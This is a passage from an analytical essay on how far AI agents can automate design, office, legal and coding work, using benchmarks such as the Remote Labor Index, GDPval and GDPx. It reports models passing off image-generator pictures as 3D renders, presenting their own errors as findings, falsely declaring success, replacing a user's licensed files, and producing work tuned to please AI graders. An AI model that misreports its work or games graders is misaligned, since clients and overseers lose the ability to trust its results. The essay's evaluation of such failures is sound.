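In one job, a client has an engagement ring with a rectangular, emerald-cut stone and wants to see it with a marquise cut, which is a long oval with a point at each end. The job requires a new 3D model and realistic pictures in rose gold and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, were crudely rounded. Jewellers usually protect the points of a marquise stone, which chip easily, with V-shaped prongs. A jeweller would notice the fault, though a buyer glancing at the picture might not.

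In another task, a tree-care company wants a flat, two-dimensional animated advertisement about a minute long. It supplies only the recorded voice-over, so the agent has to invent every character, scene and transition. The newer models' animations moved more smoothly and matched the timing of the voice-over better. Fable 5's version still fell short of professional quality, though the Center does not single out a fault in it.

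The architecture project starts from a scan of an official property plan, with photographs and measurements of an apartment. The client wants an accurate floor plan, several furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. Brand and Burnham report that the freelancer took 22 hours. With each new AI model, the plans became more accurate and the 3D models more detailed. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the bathroom, but it had used an image generator instead of rendering the picture from its 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface materials. Nobody could tell this from the picture alone, but a builder who relied on it would have no design to build from.

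These faults differ from the ones evaluators found in 2025. Mazeika and colleagues studied about 400 evaluations and found that the most common problem was poor quality, in 46% of cases, while 36% of deliverables were incomplete and 18% had corrupt, empty or unusable files. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Others produced childlike drawings made of basic geometric shapes. The successes were mostly in audio, such as separating a singer from the accompaniment, and in advertisements and logos that an image generator could make in one go.

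### The automated judge

Paying people to judge 240 projects for every new model is slow, so the Center built an automated judge. It was an agent based on a leading model that opened both versions in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers set its strictness by testing it on four older models, choosing the level at which it passed about 3% of their work, as human evaluators had. Then they gave it the work of two newer models:

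| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge passed about 43 of GPT-5.5's projects and human evaluators passed 15, so at least 28 of the judge's passes, about two in three, were wrong. The judge also wrongly passed projects by Opus 4.8. It scored the two models almost equally, although people had accepted a third more of Opus's work. It still ranked the whole set of models in nearly the right order.

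The Center thinks the judge failed because evaluating a design is itself a demanding computer task. To catch the fake bathroom, the judge had to open the 3D project and inspect the shapes, but it couldn't be relied on to operate the software. It was strict enough for the old models, whose faults were easy to see, but too lenient for work with hidden faults.

An AI company that used such a judge as the grader in training would reward fake renders as readily as real ones. Rubrics don't solve the problem either. Mazeika and colleagues tried them for each project and gave them up because a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. Kahn's point that law has no compiler applies at least as well to design.

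The judge's mistakes could also affect which model looks best. Mowshowitz notes that Opus 5.5 still leads Fable 5.2 on two benchmarks of professional work in which a judge rates the finished product, although it passes about half as many projects as Fable on the Remote Labor Index. The benchmarks contain different tasks, which could also explain the different rankings.

### A visual-effects shot, step by step

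Visual effects add things to a shot that weren't in front of the camera. Suppose a director films a woman walking across a car park for four seconds and wants a ruined stone tower behind her. Film usually runs at 24 frames a second, so the shot has 96 frames. Finishing it takes six kinds of work, which a studio may overlap.

Tracking works out where the camera was in every frame. The camera operator was walking, so the picture sways, and the tower has to sway with it or it will seem to slide over the ground. Software follows fixed points, such as the corners of parked cars, and calculates the camera's movement from how they shift. It can then predict where each point should appear and measure the error in pixels. Because software can check its results this way, it was doing most of this work long before generative AI.

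Rotoscoping separates the woman from the background in all 96 frames, so that the tower can go behind her. Artists used to trace outlines by hand, and hair and motion blur made this slow. AI now does much of this work. Evan Halleck, an effects artist on *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2022), used a tool from the AI company Runway to cut out the rocks in one scene. A specialised tool suits this task better than a general agent. MarrBench showed that agents still trace outlines poorly, and a poor outline round the woman would flicker.

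Modelling builds the tower in three dimensions and gives it a surface of weathered stone. A coding agent can do some of this by script, as with the mug. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 led Opus 5.5 by 69 points on a leaderboard for building interactive 3D scenes. On the usual Elo scale, a model with that lead would win about 60% of direct comparisons. The leaderboard compares AI systems with one another, so a high rank doesn't show that a film studio would use the tower.

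Lighting makes the tower look as if it stands under the same sky as the woman. If her shadow falls to the left and is twice her height, the tower's shadow must also fall to the left and be twice the tower's height. A 3D program calculates the shadow from the position of the sun, while an image generator produces one that looks plausible. The 3D program can also save the tower, its shadow and any dust as separate layers.

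Compositing combines the layers with the original footage. The artist matches colour, blur and film grain, and the shot is good when nobody notices the joins. No program can confirm that, so the artist judges by eye, and a model would have to rely on its vision.

Finally, the director looks at the result and asks for changes, perhaps a taller tower and less dust.

Studios more often talk about using AI for a whole sequence than for these individual steps. In July 2025 Ted Sarandos, Netflix's co-chief executive, told investors that the Argentine series *The Eternaut* contained the first finished footage made with generative AI in a Netflix original. He said the team completed the sequence, which shows a building collapsing in Buenos Aires, ten times as fast as it could have with traditional tools. The time with traditional tools is an estimate, and METR's study of programmers showed that such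 estimates can be very inaccurate. He also said that the series couldn't have afforded the sequence otherwise. If so, AI added a shot to the series without replacing an effects artist's work, although a cheaper method will surely replace such work elsewhere.

Netflix told shareholders three months later that the makers of *Happy Gilmore 2* had used generative AI, together with a system that records actors in three dimensions, to make characters look younger in an opening flashback. It also said the producers of *Billionaires' Bunker* had used generative AI before filming to explore costumes and sets, a stage when pictures only have to convey an idea. Jon Erwin, the creator of Amazon's biblical series *House of David*, said its second season used more than 350 AI shots, compared with about 70 in the first. All these statements date from 2025, and the models used are already old. The statements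 also come from people who chose which shots to make with AI, and producers will naturally choose those it does well, such as dust, crowds, ruins and distant armies.

### Finished clips and editable layers

A video generator can produce the whole shot from a sentence, without tracking, rotoscoping or a 3D model, but its output is a finished clip without separate layers. When the director asks for a taller tower, an artist with layers can change the tower's height, recalculate its shadow and recombine the layers without altering the woman. Someone with only the clip has to generate it again or ask an editing model to alter it, then check that her face, her walk and the parked cars haven't changed.

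Consistency across shots raises the same difficulty. If the tower is a 3D model, its windows stay the same from shot to shot because every picture comes from one object. A generator that makes each picture separately has to reproduce the windows every time. If each shot has an independent 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all 20 shots in a scene match is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The studio can regenerate the bad shots, but somebody has to spot them.

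In the index's first tests, about 15% of deliverables had inconsistencies, especially when agents used generators. One house, for example, looked different from one 3D view to the next. The training material for evaluators also warned about agents that delivered flat images when the client had asked for vector graphics, which a designer can enlarge and edit shape by shape.

Clients often ask explicitly for editable files, so an agent that supplies only pictures, even good ones, has done only part of the job. The brief for the bathroom requires pictures, the 3D source file, and a drawing file containing all the furniture layouts. Another brief, for a pair of earbuds, asks for five short films and the 3D models used to make them.

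Coding agents have an advantage here over image and video generators because a script is an editable version of whatever it builds, as with the mug. This may be one reason why general models have improved so quickly on the index, though better vision has probably helped too. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among the improvements, alongside coding and reasoning. The two methods also work well together. An agent can build a plain grey tower to set the size, position and shadow, and a generator can then make it look convincingly like stone, so the studio keeps control of what a director is most likely to change.

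Brand and Burnham point out that industry-standard programs such as Photoshop and Fusion 360, a design program for engineers, don't run on the Linux computers used in the tests, so the agents use weaker free alternatives. The scores may therefore understate what the same models could do in a studio, though a studio would also require files that work in the programs its staff use.

### Taste and the client's changes

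People who expect automation to spread from coding to design think a model can learn taste from human choices. A reward model could learn which of two posters people prefer, and a designer model could then train on its scores, without anyone explaining why one poster is better. Yin and colleagues got large gains this way on open-ended requests.

The index gives some support to this view. Evaluators also compared pairs of AI deliverables, picking a winner or calling a tie, and two evaluators picked opposite winners only 5.9% of the time. The automated judge ranked the models well, though it passed far too much of their work. So people share a sense of which work is better, and an automated judge can partly match it.

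But the same evaluators gave identical answers only 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, even though they were comparing work with glaring faults. Choosing between a complete video and a truncated one doesn't require taste. As such faults disappear, the remaining differences will be more a matter of preference, and Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex.

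A model also can't please everyone by learning an average. Suppose that, of 100 restaurant owners, 40 prefer a warm, old-fashioned menu, 35 a stark modern one and 25 something handwritten. A model trained on their pooled choices would offer everybody the warm menu and disappoint 60. It could instead ask each owner or show them all three, as a good designer does, and it can make three versions more cheaply than a designer can.

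The index can't measure how well agents work out what a client wants, because each job comes with a single brief. In the 2025 tests, agents were also told not to ask questions. The freelancer who did each job supplied its brief, and Mazeika and colleagues checked that it contained everything needed to complete the work. A real client may discover what she wants only after seeing two versions she dislikes. The brief for a finished job can include what she learned from those versions, so part of the designer's work may already be in it.

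The lack of revisions could bias the scores in either direction. The agents get no chance to fix their work after feedback such as "the prongs look cheap", which is how most freelancers would have passed. Programmers already routinely correct coding agents this way, and an agent doesn't tire of changes or charge extra for the fifth round. But each revision would also test whether the agent can change one thing and leave the rest alone, which depends on having separate layers to edit.

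Clients also want someone to answer for the work. If a new logo turns out to resemble a competitor's, the client wants an agency that will redraw it and perhaps share the legal costs. Netflix has a similar concern, and its guidance requires production partners to get written approval before they use generative AI in final footage or on an actor's likeness. The need for accountability is a better reason to keep one person in the process than to keep many, since one art director could answer for the output of 20 agents, much as one engineer at Anthropic approves code that Claude has written and reviewed.

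Clients' spending may settle the question sooner than arguments about taste. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study of freelance work done with Upwork and published in November 2026, found that demand was shifting between services and that projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours. OpenAI has an interest in showing that AI creates work for people, and clients with big projects may be more likely to mention AI. But on Upwork, which supplied most of the index's projects, at least some clients who want AI are still paying a person to use it.

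## Office and professional work

Most people who work at a computer write reports, fill in spreadsheets, answer letters and look things up. Language models handle documents better than pictures, so law, finance, research and administration should be easier for them than the design jobs in the Remote Labor Index, where the best model fails more than half the projects. Some tests support this, but on others the best models fail four tasks in five.

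### Blind comparison with professionals

The broadest test of office work is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer, drawn from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, described by Brand and Burnham, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a new client from a price list and has to find the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web. In another, a supervisor at a detective agency combines two investigators' reports on an insurance claim. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

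A professional also does each task. Experts then compare the two versions without knowing which is the AI's, and pick the better one or call a tie. The usual score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties.

Parity with professionals requires a score above 50%, because ties count in the AI's favour. In February 2026 the highest score was 74%, for GPT-5.2 Pro, which won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%. With the same share of ties, a model as good as the professionals would have won half of the remaining 86% and scored 57%. So models passed parity around the start of 2026, only a few months after Patwardhan and colleagues described the best ones as approaching it.

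Later models probably score higher, but OpenAI has not always published the result. An October 2026 article in EconoTimes reports that OpenAI gave no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, runs its own version of GDPval, but a model does the judging and there is no human work to compare with, so the results can rank models against one another but can't show whether they beat professionals.

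Kahn's doubts about GDPval concerned the judges. From the 66% agreement between the automated grader and the experts, who agreed with one another 71% of the time, he inferred that the grader may be wrong a third of the time. That is probably too harsh, because in some of the disagreements the expert is the one who is wrong. Suppose that one version is always better, that there are no ties, and that each expert spots the better version with probability p, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

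p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71, which gives p ≈ 0.82

If the automated grader is right with probability q, it agrees with an expert when both are right or both are wrong:

0.82q + 0.18(1 − q) = 0.66, which gives q ≈ 0.75

On these assumptions the grader errs about a quarter of the time and the experts nearly a fifth.

Errors by the judges pull every score towards 50%. If judges pick the better work 82% of the time, a model whose work was really better on 10% of tasks would win 24% of comparisons (0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.18), and one that was better on 90% would win only 76%. GDPval would therefore have made weak models look better than they were, and would now understate the lead of strong ones. But experts may also disagree because they want different things from a report, in which case there is no single right choice.

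The tasks are also tidier than real work. The account manager gets the correct price list with the request, but at a real company she might first have to find out which of three price lists is current and what discount a colleague has promised. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better when they received more context, so the results partly depend on work that someone did before the task began. The agent gets one attempt and can't ask the client anything. Brand and Burnham therefore compare these tests to SWE-bench Verified, which covers a small part of a programmer's job. They expect that when agents score highly, people will spend less time doing the work and more time delegating and checking it.

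### The work of one research organisation

Epoch AI has instead given models its own employees' work and judged the results by the standards it applies to staff. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, tried three of his own tasks on the best agents of the time, and they failed at all three (Epoch AI, *How close is AI to taking my job?*, 2026). Claude Code rebuilt the web page for a complicated economic model, but many of the rebuilt model's predictions differed widely from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that still had so many small errors after about 40 comments that Ho would have preferred to start again. ChatGPT's browser agent copied an article into the newsletter's publishing page and made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled version to more than ten thousand subscribers, an error that, unlike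 a bad draft of a program, could not have been undone.

In October Epoch AI repeated the exercise more systematically (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task, without human help.

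In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. They warn that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easy items and missed the hard ones. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

One task was to design a graphic, given many examples of Epoch's style. Fable 5.1 put so much information in its chart that the point was hard to find, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. The crowded chart resembles the overlong answers that Mahmoud and colleagues got from training on rubrics, and could have the same cause.

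The more serious failure came in a pilot experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra had to set a token budget, the maximum amount of text that each model could produce. It set the limit so low that in 22% of the runs the model under test couldn't return any answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the report would find a plausible result with numbers to support it, and would be unlikely to catch the error without asking why so many answers were blank.

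Across the 11 tasks, models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that calls for judgement. This is what we would expect if coding was automated first because it is easy to check. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

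Removing a task once AI can do it keeps the average score low, since only the unsolved tasks remain. The effect is small so far. If the chart task had stayed in as a twelfth task with full marks, and each task counted equally, the average would be about 68% instead of 65%. After several more removals, the score could stay flat while AI took over much of office work.

In November Hong tested six models again, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met Epoch's standard for employees. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* had advertised "professional outputs that match industry standards", and Fable 5.2 had just doubled the record on freelance projects. These results are compatible, because an employer can ask for more than a freelance client does. Epoch's standard is also demanding. Most new employees would probably fall short of it on their first attempt too, and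 they would then get comments and try again. Eleven tasks from one small research organisation can't settle how AI would do in an insurance office, but they show that a model can lead the general index of ability and still not produce work an employer would use without changes.

### Law and finance

Companies have also built tests for the best-paid office professions. Mercor's APEX-Agents has 480 tasks for investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Each task takes an expert about two hours. The agent works in a folder that also contains half-finished projects and other clients' files. In one task, it has to decide whether data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European law, and the folder also holds privacy laws from outside the EU.

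When Brand and Burnham reviewed Mercor's benchmark in February, the best score was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval. The messy folders in Mercor's tasks may explain some of the difference, but its experts also revised the tasks to make them harder for models, so the score doesn't measure the share of a banker's work that AI could do. The models behind these scores are now old.

The research firm SemiAnalysis launched a still harder test, GDPx, on 1 November 2026. It has 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance, chip design, biology and software engineering. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. Kan and colleagues report that less than four weeks later GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%, while Google's best model scored 10.9%. The scores understate what the top models can do, because safety filters sometimes stop them from attempting tasks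 in biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment. The law and finance tasks were so difficult for the models that Kan and colleagues also published a ranking that gives credit for partly correct work, to tell the models apart.

GDPx covers fields where the strongest models are expected to matter most, and calls it a mistake to choose fields by share of GDP, as GDPval does. This approach is reasonable for tracking the strongest models but less useful for judging whether automation will spread to all intellectual work, since GDPx deliberately leaves out fields such as government and real estate.

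GPT-6.2 Astra leads in law, finance and chip design taken together, even though it is weak at software engineering, as GPT-6 Astra was. If skill at coding produced skill in those fields, the leader in them should also be excellent at coding. So a company's progress in coding is an unreliable guide to its progress elsewhere. The method behind AI coding may still be general, since OpenAI may have improved its results in the other fields by applying the same kind of training to them directly.

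Astra 6.2's training may have left it with a weakness that matters in offices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that the model can solve extremely hard problems but struggles badly to work out what the user wants. He also thinks it is very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly. Kan and colleagues, who admire the model, find it unpleasant to work with, and blame OpenAI for pushing reinforcement learning very far while having poor examples for the model to imitate. These are impressions, and nobody outside OpenAI can check the explanation. But a client who asks a lawyer to "tidy up" a contract expects her to know which clauses to leave alone, and a model trained mainly by graders with explicit criteria would have had little practice at guessing what a client expects.

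### Administration and the cost of checking

Administrative work consists of many small steps in several programs, where one missed step can spoil the result. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test of 18 models in simulated nine-hour workdays, in which the agent's responsibilities change during the day and it has to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the other models completed fewer than 20%. Fable did well, but an employer would want more, because an agent with that rate would get through a five-day week without a failed day only 16% of the time (0.696^5) if each day is independent.

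If an agent reports its failures, a person can deal with those and ignore the rest, but otherwise someone has to check everything. Zapier, whose software connects office programs, runs a test of such workflows in which an agent must meet every requirement. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* reports that in one analysis GPT-5.4 wrongly declared success in 84% of the tasks it failed, the Claude Opus model in 72%, and Gemini in 91%. Newer models may report failures more accurately, but Epoch's tests in October still found a write-up by Fable 5 that implied it had succeeded when it hadn't.

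How much checking costs decides whether an unreliable agent is worth using. Suppose a piece of work takes a professional t hours, checking the AI's version takes r hours, and the AI's version is good enough with probability p. If it isn't, she does the work herself from the beginning. On average she spends r + (1 − p) × t hours, which is less than t whenever:

p > r / t

If a report takes seven hours to produce and one hour to check, AI saves time on average when it succeeds more than one time in seven. At a 50% success rate, a worker who redoes the failed reports herself spends an average of 4.5 hours on each. Checking a legal answer takes longer relative to the work, because the checker has to read most of the same documents. If a legal question takes two hours to answer and one hour to check, the AI has to be right more than half the time to save any time. At a 30% success rate, the worker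 loses an average of 24 minutes per question.

The formula leaves out the time a failed draft may still save her, which favours the AI. It also leaves out the bad versions she will sometimes approve, which could do far more harm than the saved hours are worth. Even so, it helps explain why lawyers and accountants can get less out of a model than programmers do. A test suite makes r very small for programmers, whatever the model's success rate.

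### Jagged AGI

An AI model can be expert at one task and poor at another that people find no harder, which researchers call jaggedness. Mollick (2026), who had early access to Fable 5.2, considers in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* whether the model counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. His answer is "almost", and he calls the result jagged AGI.

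Mollick's most ambitious test was to ask Fable to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment salespeople which parks and water projects cities were about to fund. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had handed in the plan at the end of a semester. He stopped before the business went live, partly because he feared it would take customers' money without delivering something good. He suspects it could work if a person put in a few hours a week.

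In another test, Fable rebuilt a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, covering 35 major works. Mollick found no major errors in the research and thinks the project would have taken people months. He had asked for something engaging, but the first version was a joyless fifteen-week website with tests. After he complained, Fable made a children's game in which the player rings bells. Fable made each correction in minutes, but it hadn't noticed any of the problems itself.

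Mollick is much more enthusiastic than Epoch, but he found the same weakness. The remaining gaps are rarely factual errors. They appear when somebody has to notice that correct work isn't what was wanted. Mollick isn't sure how much of this is the model's fault, since he might have specified the course better or might just have different tastes. If better instructions would fix the problem, a person still has to write them.

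Mollick's definition also excludes dealing with other people, as well as most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. A model could therefore be AGI by his standard without being able to replace an office manager.

### Why tasks are not jobs

GDPval, GDPx and the other benchmarks measure tasks rather than whole jobs. A task has a result that someone can describe and hand over, such as a quote, a chart or a case summary. A job is a collection of tasks that changes over time, together with responsibility for how they turn out.

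The best-known prediction that AI's progress on one task would end a job was about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was completely obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

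Software learned to find many things in scans, and hospitals adopted some of it, but radiologists remained in demand. In May 2025, the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. When the New York Times asked Hinton about his prediction that month, he said that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

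Most of the approved tools looked for a single condition, such as bleeding in the brain, and some did worse on scans from hospitals that hadn't supplied their training data. Even a perfect scan reader would have taken over only part of the work, because radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, discuss results with surgeons, carry out some procedures and sign the report that other doctors rely on. Suppose reading scans takes 40% of their time and AI takes over all of it. A hospital could then handle the same number of patients with 40% fewer radiologists. But if faster reading leads doctors to order two-thirds more scans, the hospital needs as many radiologists as before, because 0.6 × 1.67 is about 1.

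People who expect rapid automation can fairly object that the radiology software of 2016 to 2025 was narrow. A program that detected bleeding couldn't talk to a surgeon or choose a scan. A general model can attempt every task on the list, so when AI takes over one, the others may also be automated. On this view, radiology shows that a specialised tool doesn't replace a profession, but it is a poor guide to what a general model will do.

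Ho replies, in effect, that people are bad at listing what a job contains until AI has removed part of it. Epoch used to prepare for its podcasts by writing questions in advance. If Claude wrote better ones, the hard part would become understanding the guest's answers and asking good follow-up questions on the spot. Nobody would have listed that as a task to automate, because it had been a by-product of preparing the questions. So forecasts that reduce a job to one activity and predict when AI will master it tend to be too early.

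Ho doesn't think this protects his job for good. In February he gave even odds that AI would manage the last of his three tasks by early 2029. He expects to spend the following years supervising several AIs and doing whatever is hardest to explain to them, until "it's finally game over for my job". That would put the end of his job in the 2030s. Coding agents began to work well in late 2025, so even a forecaster who expects AI to take over his whole job expects it later than the strong form requires.

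## Whether complete automation is marketing

Premise 4 is that the remaining gaps in each field will close on roughly the schedule that coding followed. Many people doubt this because they think complete automation is a sales claim, and they have no particular view about training or graders. They argue that the people who announce complete automation are selling it, that the evidence these people offer consists of demonstrations and anecdotes, and that the last part of any job resists automation, so a tool that does most of a job can still be far from doing all of it.

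David Karpf, a professor who writes about technology and politics, holds a moderate version of this view. In *A few notes on the state of AI right now* (2026), he accepts that AI coding tools have made significant strides, because programmers he respects find them useful. He calls this "interesting, but bounded", and regards the future that AI companies promise as vaporware, meaning a product that a company announces and never delivers. Four weeks after he published this on 8 September, OpenAI released its answers to 372 open problems in mathematics, so any boundary must already include more than coding.

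Shumer, Cherny and Amodei do have a motive to exaggerate, since they all work for companies that sell AI. That is a reason to check their claims, but the claims may still be true. AI companies also publish findings that don't help sales. Google DeepMind, for example, reported no significant acceleration in its own research. Sceptics also have newsletters and books to promote, and Karpf invites readers of his essay to preorder his book.

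### Marcus's case against Shumer

Marcus called Shumer's essay "weaponized hype", and his main complaint was about reliability. He points out that Shumer gives no data showing that coding systems can write whole complex apps without errors, and that Shumer relies on METR's time horizons without mentioning that the threshold is 50% success. Kahn reports that Marcus also noted that METR publishes an 80% threshold. A system that meets that threshold can still fail one time in five, which most businesses don't want either.

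Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours at a 50% success threshold, but it could work reliably for much less time. If the risk of a fatal mistake were the same in every minute of work, a model that got through five hours half the time would get through roughly 1.6 hours 80% of the time, and four minutes 99% of the time.

On the same assumption that mistakes arrive at a steady rate, the 99% horizon doubles whenever the 50% horizon does. Growing from four minutes to five hours takes about six doublings, which is three and a half years at seven months per doubling and two years at four months. Marcus's objection would therefore postpone reliable five-hour coding work to between late 2027 and mid-2029, but would not rule it out. Real mistakes don't arrive at a steady rate, so these dates are only illustrative, and they don't cover law or design.

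Marcus also answers Shumer's anecdotes with another. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who is often optimistic about AI, found Claude Code sometimes perfect and sometimes maddening. She had an English teacher's permission to use recordings of English sounds in an app. Claude deleted them and put in AI-generated sounds that were all subtly wrong. An automatic test would probably have found every sound file it expected.

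Marcus concedes that something changed in the months before the essay, and that people can now leave the newest systems running for longer. He thinks this makes them more dangerous, because people stop checking a system that is usually right.

### Devin, the "first AI software engineer"

In March 2024 a start-up called Cognition introduced Devin as a fully autonomous software engineer. One of its videos, "Devin's Upwork Side Hustle", misleadingly seemed to show Devin earning money by completing a freelance job. According to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*, the veteran programmer Carl Brown objected in April that Devin hadn't done the advertised job and had spent time fixing errors in code it had written. The person who posted the job then released a video supporting Brown.

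Cognition began selling Devin to the public in December 2024 for $500 a month. *Testing Devin* (tuliren, 2024) describes ten tasks that an engineer at Liquid AI gave Devin on the company's chat application. Devin succeeded fully at the simplest task and partly at another, at a cost of $212. At the research company Answer.AI, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) recorded 14 failures, three successes and three inconclusive results in 20 tasks in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*.

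Devin's failures wasted time as well as money. When asked to deploy several applications in a way the hosting service doesn't allow, Devin spent more than a day trying and invented features that didn't exist. One member of the team worked through Devin's attempts at a feature for several hours, gave up, and wrote it himself in about 90 minutes. The three also found no pattern that would predict which tasks would work. A tool that always succeeds at the same 15% of tasks is useful if its users know which ones, but Devin's users could find out only by trying.

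Cognition had published a much more accurate figure alongside the video, reporting that Devin resolved 13.86% of the problems on SWE-bench, about three times as many as earlier systems. In the independent tests, Devin fully succeeded on 10% and 15% of the tasks. Those tests used small samples and a newer version of Devin, so the match is partly luck, but anyone who relied on the benchmark score rather than the video would have had roughly the right expectation.

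Devin still had some value despite the bad tests. Four months after his disappointing start, the same engineer thought it was a good investment at $500 a month and had also subscribed for his own projects. In *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), tuliren compares Devin to three to five interns per engineer, and says one person can't manage more because somebody has to finish the work Devin starts. He still found that it failed as soon as a task became slightly more complex.

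Amplifying (2026), a site that tracks coding agents, ranks Devin sixth of 47. Only two of the 1,805 recent public pull requests it sampled were by Devin, though its data leave out large companies' private code. Cognition says use by such companies grew 50% a month for six months, which would be an elevenfold rise. Devin became a real product, but Cognition announced it in 2024 as an engineer, and more than two years later most code changes at Google DeepMind still need a person to steer or contribute.

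### Amodei's 90%

Forecasts are easier to check than demonstrations because they come with dates. In March 2025 Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He added in the same answer that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions. Like many readers, Fore (2025) took him to mean all the code anyone produces (*Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*).

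On that reading he was badly wrong. When the six months were up, The Information asked Claude to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code.

In an October 2025 interview, Amodei defended the forecast by applying it to Anthropic, among other companies. He called it "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then narrowed this to "many teams" when the interviewer pressed him. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that AIs wrote more like 50% of merged code across Anthropic, meaning the code that engineers accept into the shared codebase. It found a figure near 90% plausible only if the count included scripts that someone runs once and throws away. Redwood guessed that a fair version of the forecast would come true after 9 to 15 months.

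Anthropic's later figures suggest that this guess was about right or slightly early. The company gave a range of 70% to 90% ten months after the forecast, and a figure of over 90% after 18 months. So the change Amodei expected within three to six months took somewhere between ten and 18 months at the firm best placed to make it happen.

Redwood was more troubled by the defence than by the error, because Anthropic has an incentive to make progress look fast. Redwood trusts precise figures in Anthropic's formal documents and gives little weight to the chief executive's spontaneous remarks, which is a sensible way to treat any company's claims about its own products.

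The rest of the industry is further behind, though no single number measures it:

- Code written by AI made up 26.9% of production code between November 2025 and February 2026, up from 22% a quarter earlier. Lenz's *What percentage of code is written by AI in 2026?* takes this from an analysis of 4.2 million developers by ShiftMag.
- Developers who answered a survey by Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code, estimated that AI generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. They expected 55% in 2026 and 65% in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).
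- The 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming software, put the AI-generated share at 47%, as Cross (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*. About 23% of developers still write most of their code by hand, and agents generate only a tenth of what they produce, according to JetBrains Research (2026).
- Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) notes that the figures don't measure the quality or usefulness of the software.

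GitHub's figure is a minimum because it covers only agents the company can detect. It has risen so fast that 90% within a few years is believable, but Amodei's forecast would then have come true years late for the whole industry, compared with months late at Anthropic.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

One famous forecast proves little about forecasters in general. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own, and found nearly everyone too cautious. Superforecasters and the general public missed by the most, and AI experts by less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. If they said something would happen in six months, it tended to happen in six to 18. These are some of the comparisons he makes:

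| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the average forecast) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
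| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion (the *AI 2027* scenario) | About $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| When AI will solve an open problem such as a Millennium Problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

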